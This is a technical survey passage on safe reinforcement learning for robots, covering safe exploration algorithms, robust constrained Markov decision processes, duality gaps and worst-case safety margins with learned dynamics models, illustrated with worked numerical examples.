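Yang and colleagues tested SEE on the track problem (a "double integrator"), a pendulum and a unicycle that has to avoid a rectangular obstacle. The unicycle's state has three dimensions and the others have two. No violations occurred in any test. The table shows how much of the largest truly safe zone SEE found and how many rounds it took.

| Task | Setting | Rounds | Share of zone found |
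|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Default: initial error radius 2, Lipschitz constant 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Track | Initial error radius 10 | 11 | 100% |
| Track | Dynamics known exactly only at the rest point | 1 | 0.04% |
| Track | Lipschitz constant 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Track | Lipschitz constant 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Pendulum | Default: initial error radius 3, Lipschitz constant 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | Larger region with exactly known dynamics | 7 | 62.71% |
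| Pendulum | Initial error radius 4 | 6 | 10.10% |
| Pendulum | Lipschitz constant 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle | No region with exactly known dynamics | 10 | 95.78% |

In the default track problem, the learner had the exact dynamics for a small area around the rest point, which gave it a safe place to start. The unicycle didn't need such an area because it was safe even under the rough initial model when it was at the edge furthest from the obstacle and facing away from it.

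The results depend sharply on the Lipschitz constant. On the track, overestimating it by 10% added only two rounds, but overestimating it by 15% stopped exploration almost immediately. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, but never below the true value. However, the robot gets no reliable warning when the value becomes too low. They also describe estimating the constant statistically by repeatedly taking the steepest change in a sample of recorded transitions and fitting a distribution to these maxima, but this estimate could also be too low.

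On the pendulum, SEE found only about half of the safe zone under the default settings. The paper suggests that safe data may not be enough to identify the rest, or that the simplified pruning may have left impossible outcomes in the model. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the track, the initial model was a ball around each true next state, so it was well-calibrated by construction. The absence of violations there was therefore expected from the proof, and is no evidence that a designer could build such a model without already knowing the dynamics. For a real robot, Yang and colleagues suggest using plausible ranges for unknown quantities such as mass and friction. They also point out that a model can miss the true next state without endangering the robot, as long as it includes another state at least as dangerous.

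### When the robot knows where it will land but not whether it is safe

In related work, the learner knows how its moves work but not which places are safe, like the Mars rover described earlier. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, which gradually certifies new states as safe from noisy safety measurements. With high probability, it explores everything it can safely reach.

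Exploring everything can waste time. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, which adds safety checks to an existing algorithm that ignores safety. GoOSE investigates whether a state is safe only when that algorithm proposes visiting it. It also extends safety certificates further in each round. If each state in a chain of 50 is enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs 49 rounds to certify them all and GoOSE needs one.

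Both methods estimate safety with Gaussian processes, which slow down as data accumulate. Murali and colleagues instead estimate the safety of each place as a weighted average of measurements within a fixed distance, $\lambda$. A new measurement changes only the running totals for nearby places, so the update takes the same time however much data the rover already has. Part of the estimate's error bound shrinks with more data, but the rest stays fixed at $L\lambda$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which safety changes with distance. With their settings of $L = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 1$, the bound never falls below 0.08.

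Murali and colleagues tested their method on terrain data from Mars, where it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and entered no unsafe states. A Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and entered one. Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the Gaussian-process method. The 1,979 can't be a count of different safe cells, because they describe the terrain as a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe.

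These methods assume that each move has a single, known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for a rover that skids, but assumes that the probability of each outcome is known. In the version for finite problems, the rover enters a new state only if it can get there and back without any possible skid taking it outside the states it has classified as safe. The designer must still supply the list of possible next states.

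### Learning from analogous actions

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) deals with random transitions whose possible outcomes the learner doesn't know. Its main example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing one between two tall buildings. The same movement has the same effect on both ropes.

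The designer tells the agent which outcomes on one rope correspond to which outcomes on the other, and how much their probabilities can differ in total. The agent also knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least $\tau$. Suppose $\tau = 0.05$ and the total difference is at most 0.0125. If a slip can't happen on the practice rope, its probability on the high rope is at most 0.0125. Since this is below 0.05, the slip can't happen there either, so the agent can rule out a fatal outcome on the high rope before stepping onto it.

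The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), starts with a set of safe actions and uses optimistic estimates to plan the most rewarding route it can. If every state and action on that route is certified, it follows the route. Otherwise it looks for safe actions analogous to the uncertified ones and tries those. To certify a new action, it also has to certify a way back, so every action on the return path needs a close enough analogue. For the full guarantee, Roderick and colleagues require the total difference to be at most $\tau/4$, as in the example. This limit leaves room for errors in the agent's estimates.

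With high probability, ASE never takes a dangerous action, and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy has a fixed limit. It does this without a list of possible next states, which confirms that the argument of Shi and colleagues applies only when safe actions provide no information about the doubtful ones. But the guarantee requires at least on the order of $S/\tau^2$ samples for each state and action. With 100 states and $\tau = 0.05$, this is 40,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with 318 for simple counting.

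Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by danger and on a simple platform game. ASE reached no unsafe states in either. Three algorithms that used the same analogies but ignored safety reached between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states on average in the grid, and between 83 and 768 in the game. ASE also took far fewer poor steps than other safe algorithms that explored in every direction.

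In the platform game, the designer treated two positions as analogous if they had the same surface type and differed only horizontally. On a real floor, the analogy would be false if the designer had classed a wet patch as ordinary concrete. The robot might then step onto the patch expecting not to slip, and more practice on dry concrete would not correct the mistake.

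## What changes when the worst case is taken over transition probabilities?

When the worst case is taken over transition probabilities, the expected cost must stay within the limit under every plausible transition kernel. A single unlucky run may still exceed the limit, but a moderate error in the estimated probabilities can't push the expected cost over it. This requirement is weaker than a hard constraint, whose guarantee covers every possible next state, however unlikely.

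### The worst average

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set, $\mathcal P$, which contains every kernel that might be the true one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973, although research on it only became active in the mid-2000s. With a cost limit, the problem becomes a robust constrained Markov decision process:

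$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal P} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \xi.$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\xi$ is the budget.

Suppose an action can lead to three next states, from which the robot can expect future costs of 0, 1 and 10. An engineer's best estimate, the nominal kernel, gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the expected cost is 0.75. If the estimate could have misplaced up to 0.1 of the total probability, the worst case moves that 0.1 from the cheapest outcome to the most expensive one:

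$$0.60 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 10 = 1.75.$$

| Test | Cost | Within a limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost under the nominal kernel | 0.75 | Yes |
| Highest expected cost in the uncertainty set | 1.75 | Yes |
| Worst next state | 10 | No |

This action passes the robust test even though it could lead to the highest-cost state 15% of the time. A larger set makes the test stricter. Each additional 0.01 of probability that can move to that state adds 0.1 to the worst-case average cost, so the action would fail if more than 0.125 could move. If the set allowed any probabilities, the worst-case average would be 10, the cost of the worst next state.

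As with a confidence set, the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true kernel.

### How rectangularity makes planning possible

Finding the worst probabilities is easy for one action, but in a longer task the choices at different steps interact. Researchers often imagine an adversary who picks the kernel. The uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately:

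$$\mathcal P = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal P_{s,a},$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ contains the possible probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$. A looser version, called s-rectangularity, requires separate choices only for different states, so the probabilities for two actions in the same state may depend on each other.

With separate choices, the worst expected cost of a policy follows a step-by-step recursion:

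$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_c(s').$$

$V_c(s')$ is the average of $Q_c(s',a')$ over the actions $a'$ that the policy might take in $s'$. The maximum is calculated as in the three-number example. An algorithm can solve the equation by applying it repeatedly, as with the danger score in SEE. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds.

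Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on a traveller who moves between $n$ cities along fixed roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home city. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each city must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. Under this rule, the traveller returns home after at most $n$ steps on average, and the total return can't be lower than

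$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

The adversary can push the return down to this value only if the roads allow a tour that visits every city once before returning home. Computing the worst return would therefore also determine whether such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. The problem is hard because the rule about incoming roads makes the probabilities in one city depend on those in others.

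A better recursion would not remove this difficulty in general. Grand-Clément shows that this kind of recursion gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular after adding all weighted averages of its kernels.

### When the adversary has too much freedom

Choosing the worst case separately at each state makes planning easier, but it can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a robot passes a ledge on its left and later one on its right. A steady wind blows from one side for the whole trip and adds 0.4 to the expected cost at whichever ledge it blows the robot towards. The total is 0.4 for either wind direction. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between the ledges, which raises the worst-case total to 0.8. With a limit of 0.5, the robot would reject the route even though it meets the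 limit in either wind.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) argues that planning a drone's policy only for the worst wind might be too conservative, because the wind doesn't react to that policy. It also shows that the worst case can fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. In its example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another does so with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is zero and neither action reaches that state, so all policies have the same worst-case return. The second action is better whenever $\xi$ is above zero, and at $\xi = 0.5$ it earns about 6.2 while the first earns 4.5. Abate and colleagues therefore look among the policies with the best worst-case return for one that no other policy dominates. A policy dominates another if it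 does at least as well under every kernel and better under at least one.

One can also limit the adversary directly, as in a model Grand-Clément describes called "lightning does not strike twice", which allows at most $k$ departures from the nominal kernel in each run. If a trip has ten stretches, each with an expected cost of 0.1 normally and 0.4 in the worst case, the worst total is 4 under a rectangular set and 1.6 with at most two departures. The planner can handle this limit by adding the number of past departures to the state, much as it can add the remaining damage budget. But the agent then has to know when a departure has occurred, and a robot that slips usually can't tell whether the chance of slipping was 5% or 15%.

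### Different worst cases for reward and cost

The kernel that is worst for cost need not be the worst for reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and two actions. It could describe a robot that is working or charging. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at work, where it can carry on or look for a charger. A search fails with probability $p$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of charging, the robot returns to work.

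Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the robot must charge for a discounted total of at least 0.1 steps, whatever $p$ is. The reward is lowest when $p = 0.25$, because the robot then finds a charger easily and spends more time away from work. The charging total is lowest when $p = 0.75$. If the robot searches with probability $x$ at each working step, the two worst-case totals are

$$V_0 = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_1 = \frac{0.125x}{0.5+0.0625x}.$$

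The best policy searches just often enough to meet the requirement, with $x \approx 0.42$, and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. This is a cautious estimate, because $p$ can't be 0.25 and 0.75 at once.

### Why the Lagrangian method can fail

The Lagrangian method is the usual way to handle a constraint. It gives the constraint a weight $\lambda$, looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$V_0 + \lambda\,(V_1 - 0.1),$$

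and adjusts the weight until the constraint holds. In ordinary constrained problems, this works because of strong duality. For each weight, one can find the highest weighted total that any policy achieves. Strong duality means that the lowest of these totals equals the reward of the best policy that meets the constraint.

If the robot knew $p$, strong duality would hold. The robot is always either working or charging, so $V_0 + V_1$ would be 2 for every policy. At a weight of 1, all policies, including the best one, would have the same weighted total.

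When $p$ is uncertain, never searching has the highest total for weights below about 2.45, and always searching has the highest total above that. At 2.45 both have a total of 1.755, while the best policy has 1.727. This difference of about 0.027 is the duality gap. No weight gives the best policy the highest total. Never searching breaks the requirement, and always searching meets it but has a worst-case reward of only 1.455.

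Ma and colleagues require a charging total of 1 instead of 0.1 in their numerical example. No policy can guarantee more than about 0.22, so that version has no solution. Their general formulas still give a small gap for a requirement of 0.1.

The gap disappears if the robot may choose between policies at random at the start of each episode. If it always searches in 45% of episodes and never searches in the rest, its worst-case charging total averages 0.1 and its worst-case reward averages 1.755. However, the robot then never charges in 55% of episodes. Ma and colleagues note that earlier work proved strong duality for this kind of randomisation. They also caution that a Lagrangian algorithm might still find the best policy despite a duality gap.

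### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

The algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does without a weight. It treats the reward as one more constraint, with a threshold $d_0$ that rises as the algorithm finds better policies. In each iteration, it estimates the current policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value for every constraint. It allows a tolerance $\delta$ and then does one of the following:

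- If a constraint falls short by more than $\delta$, it changes the policy to improve that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than $\delta$ below $d_0$, it changes the policy to improve the reward.
- If the reward and all constraints are within tolerance, it saves the policy and sets $d_0$ to that policy's reward.

RRPO builds on CRPO, an earlier algorithm that improves the reward whenever the constraints hold. Near the constraint limit, CRPO can alternate between reward and constraints without keeping track of the best safe policy it has found.

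In the published pseudocode, RRPO saves a policy without updating it. If its estimates are exact, the same policy passes the same tests in the next iteration, and the algorithm makes no further progress. When it saves a policy, an implementation would also have to take a step to improve the reward, or set $d_0$ higher than the reward already reached.

To improve the reward or a constraint, numbered $i$, RRPO shifts probability towards actions with a higher worst-case value $Q_i$:

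$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,Q_i(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_t}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have values of 1.0 and 0.8, a step with $\eta = \gamma = 0.5$ raises the better action's probability from 50% to 55%. The worst kernel affects this step only through $Q_i$, so RRPO can use any uncertainty set for which worst-case values can be computed.

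After $T$ iterations, the saved policy's expected worst-case reward is within an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + c$$

of the best achievable, and it misses each constraint by at most an amount of the same order. Here $c$ is the largest total probability by which two kernels in the set can differ for the same state and action. It is 0.5 in the charging example. Running RRPO a hundred times longer reduces the first term tenfold but leaves the second unchanged. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the set is small, which is also when robustness matters least. Ma and colleagues added the term $c$ after public comments on an earlier version revealed an error in the proof.

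Another method, based on the epigraph form of the problem, avoids the leftover error due to $c$, but it takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. RRPO takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations to get within $\epsilon$ plus that error. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the epigraph method takes 10,000 iterations and RRPO takes 100.

Ma and colleagues first tested RRPO on a four-by-six grid with a short route past obstacles and a longer, safer one. Moves never slipped during training but could slip in the test. CRPO learned the short route, while RRPO learned the longer one. In a second task, an underpowered car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, but when gravity was 20% stronger, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO.

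CRPO plans for a single transition kernel, so comparing RRPO with it in these two tests shows the benefit of robustness but not of avoiding the Lagrangian method. A third test, which used a simulated running robot with an energy limit, included a robust Lagrangian method. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than that method, though an algorithm that ignored the limit earned the most.

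### Moving the next state instead of the probabilities

So far, moving a given amount of probability has counted the same regardless of how far apart the two outcomes are. This can make the worst case implausible. If the adversary in the three-number example could move probability to any state on the platform, including a far corner with a future cost of 100, the worst-case average would rise to 10.75.

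*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure that can take distance into account. Optimal transport cost is the lowest total cost of turning one probability distribution into another, given a cost for each move. If the cost of a move is its distance and the limit is half a centimetre, the adversary can shift every landing by half a centimetre or one landing in ten by 5 centimetres. If every move has the same cost, the limit applies to the total probability moved, as in the three-number example.

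Queeney and colleagues prove that finding the worst kernel in such a set is equivalent to finding the worst way to shift each observed next state. The algorithm can therefore change the next state in a recorded transition and use the result to estimate future reward and cost. One neural network produces shifts that lower the reward, and another produces shifts that raise the cost.

In the experiments, the shifts averaged about 2% of the change in each coordinate. If the robot moved 50 centimetres, the algorithm might treat it as having moved 51. A coordinate that didn't change in the recorded transition can't change in the altered one, so the set excludes some disturbances, such as a sideways push on a robot that moved straight ahead.

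Queeney and colleagues trained policies on five tasks with simulated carts and walking robots, then tested them in simulations with altered physical properties. A policy passed a test if its total cost over 1,000 steps was at most 100. Costs and rewards in the table are relative to those of standard safe learning.

| Training method | Tests passed | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
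| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Adversary interferes with 10% of actions | 88% | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Adversary interferes with 5% of actions | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Simulations that vary the property tested | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Simulations that vary a different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-averse weighting of possible models | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |

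Varying the simulation helped little if the designer chose the wrong property to vary. Optimal transport perturbations did not require the designer to predict which property would change. The 13% of failures are consistent with the theory, since the altered environments may lie outside the uncertainty set and the networks only approximate the worst shifts.

### Weighting levels of disturbance

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid searching for a worst kernel. It sorts kernels into levels by their distance from the nominal kernel and gives each group of levels a weight, known as a fuzzy measure. Unlike probabilities, the weights of two levels need not add up to the weight of the pair.

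For example, suppose a mild disturbance leaves an expected future reward of 10 and a strong one leaves 4. Each level has a weight of 0.3 on its own, but the pair has a weight of 1. The remaining 0.4 goes to the worse outcome, which gives a cautious average, called a Choquet integral:

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8.$$

An ordinary average with equal weights would be 7. For costs, the remaining weight goes to the higher cost.

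Wan and colleagues prove that planning with these averages is equivalent to solving the robust constrained problem. But the theorem assumes that the weights allow only kernels in the uncertainty set, and that the allowed kernels include the worst one for reward and the worst one for cost, so whoever sets the weights must already have accounted for the worst cases.

The implementation they describe also loses the caution. A neural network produces the weights $g_1, \dots, g_K$ of the individual levels, and its last step, a softmax, makes them add up to 1. A number $\nu$ determines how much extra weight groups of levels receive, and it has to satisfy

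$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} (1+\nu g_k) = 1+\nu.$$

When the individual weights add up to 1, the only permitted solution is $\nu = 0$. The weights are then ordinary probabilities, and no weight is left for the worse outcome. Apart from a tiny numerical adjustment, the algorithm computes an ordinary weighted average over random disturbances of the state. It also trains the policy with the Lagrangian method, so a duality gap could still matter if the averages were worst-case values.

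Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three existing safe-learning methods. They tested it on eight tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone, with disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics. They report significant improvements in safety and control. These results support training with disturbances, but they are not evidence that the method finds the worst case.

### Safety during training

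RRPO, optimal transport perturbations and Fuz-RL are designed to produce a final policy that is safe under many transition kernels, but none of them guarantees that the policies used during training are safe.

RRPO updates the policy to improve a constraint only after the current policy has violated it. Its proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability, even under that policy's worst-case transition kernel. Ma and colleagues suggest random starting states as one way to ensure this. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real platform it could mean starting a robot in a dangerous position.

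Optimal transport perturbations alter only recorded data, so they add no danger while the robot is collecting it. The method had the lowest total training cost of those Queeney and colleagues compared. Training with an adversary had the highest, because the adversary interfered in the training environment itself. However, the low cost is only an experimental result, and Queeney and colleagues do not address safe exploration directly.

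Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a robust agent to protect a second agent while it learns. They train the first agent, the "guide", in a simulator and disturb its actions so that it learns to cope with different dynamics. The second agent, the "student", then learns the real task. In each episode, the student acts until a step incurs a cost, and the guide controls the rest.

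If the guide stays within its expected-cost limit for every transition kernel close enough to the simulator's, it provably does so for every kernel in the real environment's uncertainty set. The proof requires a way to translate real states into simulator states without losing information about safety. There is no general formula for how strong the disturbances in the simulator must be. In the experiments, some guides trained with disturbances allowed the student to learn without any violations, while guides trained without them did not.

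The theorem covers the guide's behaviour but not the student's. The guide takes over only after a cost has occurred. This may be acceptable under a cost budget, but it is too late if the first cost is a fall.

A guide can also be too cautious to be useful. In many environments, doing nothing is safe under every transition kernel, but a student learns nothing from a guide that stands still. Zubia and colleagues therefore reward the guide for moving around while it trains in the simulator.

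## Can worst-case margins be computed with large learned models?

The step-by-step recursion for the worst transition kernel works if there are few enough states to list. But a real car has continuous positions, speeds and steering angles, and a learner has to fit a model of its dynamics to data. Several recent methods replace the exact worst case with a computable substitute, such as a penalty for uncertainty, a handful of sampled models or a margin based on past prediction errors.

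### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

Most of these methods assume that the next state is $f(s,a)$ plus noise, where the function $f$ is unknown. From its data, the learner calculates a prediction $\mu_j(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_j(s,a)$ for each coordinate $j$ of the next state. The plausible models are all the functions that stay within a band around the prediction:

$$\mathcal F = \{f : |f_j(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma_j(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a, j\}.$$

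This is a confidence set, with $\beta$ large enough to include the true function with high probability. As in the robust problem, the expected total cost $J_c(\pi,f)$ of a policy $\pi$ has to stay within the limit $d$ for every $f$ in the set:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F} J_c(\pi,f) \le d.$$

This maximum covers infinitely many functions, and the worst one may not follow the same edge of the band everywhere. For a car on a winding road, the worst push might be to the left now and to the right after the next bend.

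The learner could divide the space into cells and apply the recursion to those, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A small race car used in several of the tests below has seven state coordinates and two controls, so ten values for each would give a billion combinations. The car's model also takes recent measurements and controls to allow for delays, which brings it to 45 inputs and $10^{45}$ combinations. The learner would also have to redo the calculation for every policy it considers and after every episode. Wendl and colleagues call the maximisation intractable, even though it defines the quantity they want.

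### How small errors grow

A model that is accurate for one step can be far off after fifty. Suppose its one-step prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and that the system has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so two states a distance $e$ apart lead to next states at most $Le$ apart. The error after each step is then at most $L$ times the previous error plus $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps, this adds up to at most

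$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1},$$

or $T\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. The table gives this limit for a one-step error of 1 centimetre.

| Lipschitz constant | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 57 cm | 12 m |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 1.9 m | 455 m |

The system damps errors when $L$ is below 1 and can amplify them when $L$ is above 1, as happens with a pole balanced on its end. With $L = 1.1$, guaranteeing an error below 10 centimetres after 50 steps would require a one-step error below 0.09 millimetres.

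Random noise makes a better bound possible if the limit is on expected cost. If noise moves a robot by about 10 centimetres per step and the model is wrong by 1 millimetre, the predicted and true distributions of the next position overlap almost completely. The error therefore rarely changes what happens. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected total costs under two models differ by at most

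$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest difference between the models in any coordinate, $d_x$ is the number of coordinates and $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step. One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the models can diverge, and the other allows for the cost that might follow.

With four coordinates, $\sigma_w = 0.1$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.00001$, the bound is 0.5 for 50 steps and 2 for 100. This growth is much slower than exponential, but the required accuracy is still extreme. The bound becomes weaker as the noise shrinks, so it is little use for a nearly deterministic robot. According to the paper, the bound grows exponentially under a weaker assumption about the noise.

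### Exploring where the model is least certain

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a safety guarantee for a learner that models its dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is small near past data and larger elsewhere. The model uses a function called a kernel to describe how strongly the outcomes of similar actions are related. The proof requires a suitable kernel, a known bound on how complicated the true dynamics are relative to that kernel, normally distributed noise and at least one safe policy to start with.

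The algorithm, ActSafe, keeps a set of safe policies. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$\max_{f} J_c(\pi',f) + D(\pi,\pi') \le d,$$

where the maximum is over the plausible models and $D$ limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. With a limit of 10 and a worst plausible cost of 8 for $\pi'$, the algorithm can add policies up to a distance of 2 away. If more data reduce the worst plausible cost to 6, it can add policies up to 4 away.

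ActSafe first ignores reward and runs the safe policy that visits the states and actions where its model is least certain. The data lower the worst plausible costs, so more policies can be certified as safe. After a set number of episodes, the algorithm starts optimizing reward. Like the safety bonuses of LSVI-NEW, the first phase has the learner run low-reward policies that help it certify better ones.

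With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the learner could reach by such expansions. However, the number of episodes required for this guarantee includes a factor of $T^6$, where $T$ is the episode length, so doubling $T$ multiplies that number by at least 64.

Policies must also be very similar for the distance $D$ between them to be small. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the constants for the cost, the highest cost per step and the dynamics are all 1. Policies within a distance of 2 can then differ by only about 0.00008 in each action, where actions might range from −1 to 1.

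The practical version drops this distance and accepts any policy whose worst plausible cost is within the limit. It still needs that worst-case cost, which the experiments approximate by adding a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring a pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes each. A version that treated the mean prediction as correct incurred safety costs but reached a higher reward.

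For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues instead used an ensemble, which is several neural networks trained on the same task, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions disagreed. The learner first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to be safe. Afterwards it violated the constraint much less than other algorithms did, but in three tasks where reward was rare, it still broke the limit once.

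### Checking a finite set of sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws $M$ complete functions from the Gaussian process and requires a policy to be safe under all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m) \le d-\Delta_\zeta \quad\text{for } m = 1,\dots,M.$$

The sample only has to include one function within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics in every coordinate, for every state and action. It does not have to include the worst plausible model. If the limit is 10 and $\Delta_\zeta$ is 0.5, the policy's expected cost must be at most 9.5 under every sampled function, because any of them could be the close one. The expected cost under the true dynamics differs by at most 0.5 from the expected cost under the close function, so it is at most 10.

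Covering the truth this closely can take an enormous sample. For a failure probability of $\delta$, the theorem requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

Here $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the learner's initial model, and $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from a zero-centred process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. If that probability is about 5% ($\varphi(\zeta) = 3$), $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sample needs 444 functions for one coordinate, about 66,000 for two and 1.5 billion for four. A larger $\zeta$ would reduce these numbers but increase $\Delta_\zeta$, which would leave less of the budget to use.

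The algorithm, SBSRL, also handles exploration through a constraint. Its policy maximises reward but must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. Exploration ends once no safe policy can meet that minimum. A badly chosen minimum can slow learning, but in theory it can't make the robot less safe.

The Gaussian-process experiments used 30 samples, probably far fewer than the theorem requires. The main runs also drew each step's outcome independently instead of following one function throughout, which the theorem does not cover. They penalised violations instead of ruling them out. The algorithm still broke no limits on the pendulum or cart tasks, but a variant that drew new functions after every episode exceeded the cart task's limit of 1.5 by about 0.006 on average.

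For larger problems, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five networks and learns a separate estimate of future cost for each. The hardware test used the small race car, which makes 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. SBSRL started with 25,000 transitions recorded using a safe but mediocre policy, then trained on the real car for 75 episodes. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout. A version that used the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs during training.

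The cost in this test is the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and a car can stay within the limit of 15 despite minor contact with the tyres.

### When to switch to a fallback policy

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, lets a learner try a new policy as long as it can still afford to return to a cautious one. Before each action, it calculates

$$\Phi_t = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t),$$

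where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. If $\Phi_t$ is below the limit $d$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the limit is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot's first three steps cost 2, 1 and 2, so its discounted cost is

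$$2 + 0.9\times1 + 0.81\times2 = 4.52.$$

It proposes an action with $Q = 7$. The sum is $4.52 + 0.729\times7 \approx 9.62$, so the robot may take it. The action costs 1.5, which raises the total so far to 5.61. If the next action also has $Q = 7$, the sum is $5.61 + 0.656\times7 \approx 10.21$, and the robot switches to the fallback. With a better model, that second action might have $Q = 6$, which would lower the sum to 9.55 and let the robot continue.

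To calculate $Q$ without searching for the worst model, SOOPER simulates the fallback under the mean prediction and adds $\lambda\|\sigma(s,a)\|$ to the cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the result at least as high as the true worst case. Their formula is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four coordinates, $\bar C = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940, so an uncertainty of just 0.001 adds about 6 to the cost of a single step. In tests on the cart task, larger values of $\lambda$ kept costs within the limit more consistently, while smaller ones gave better performance.

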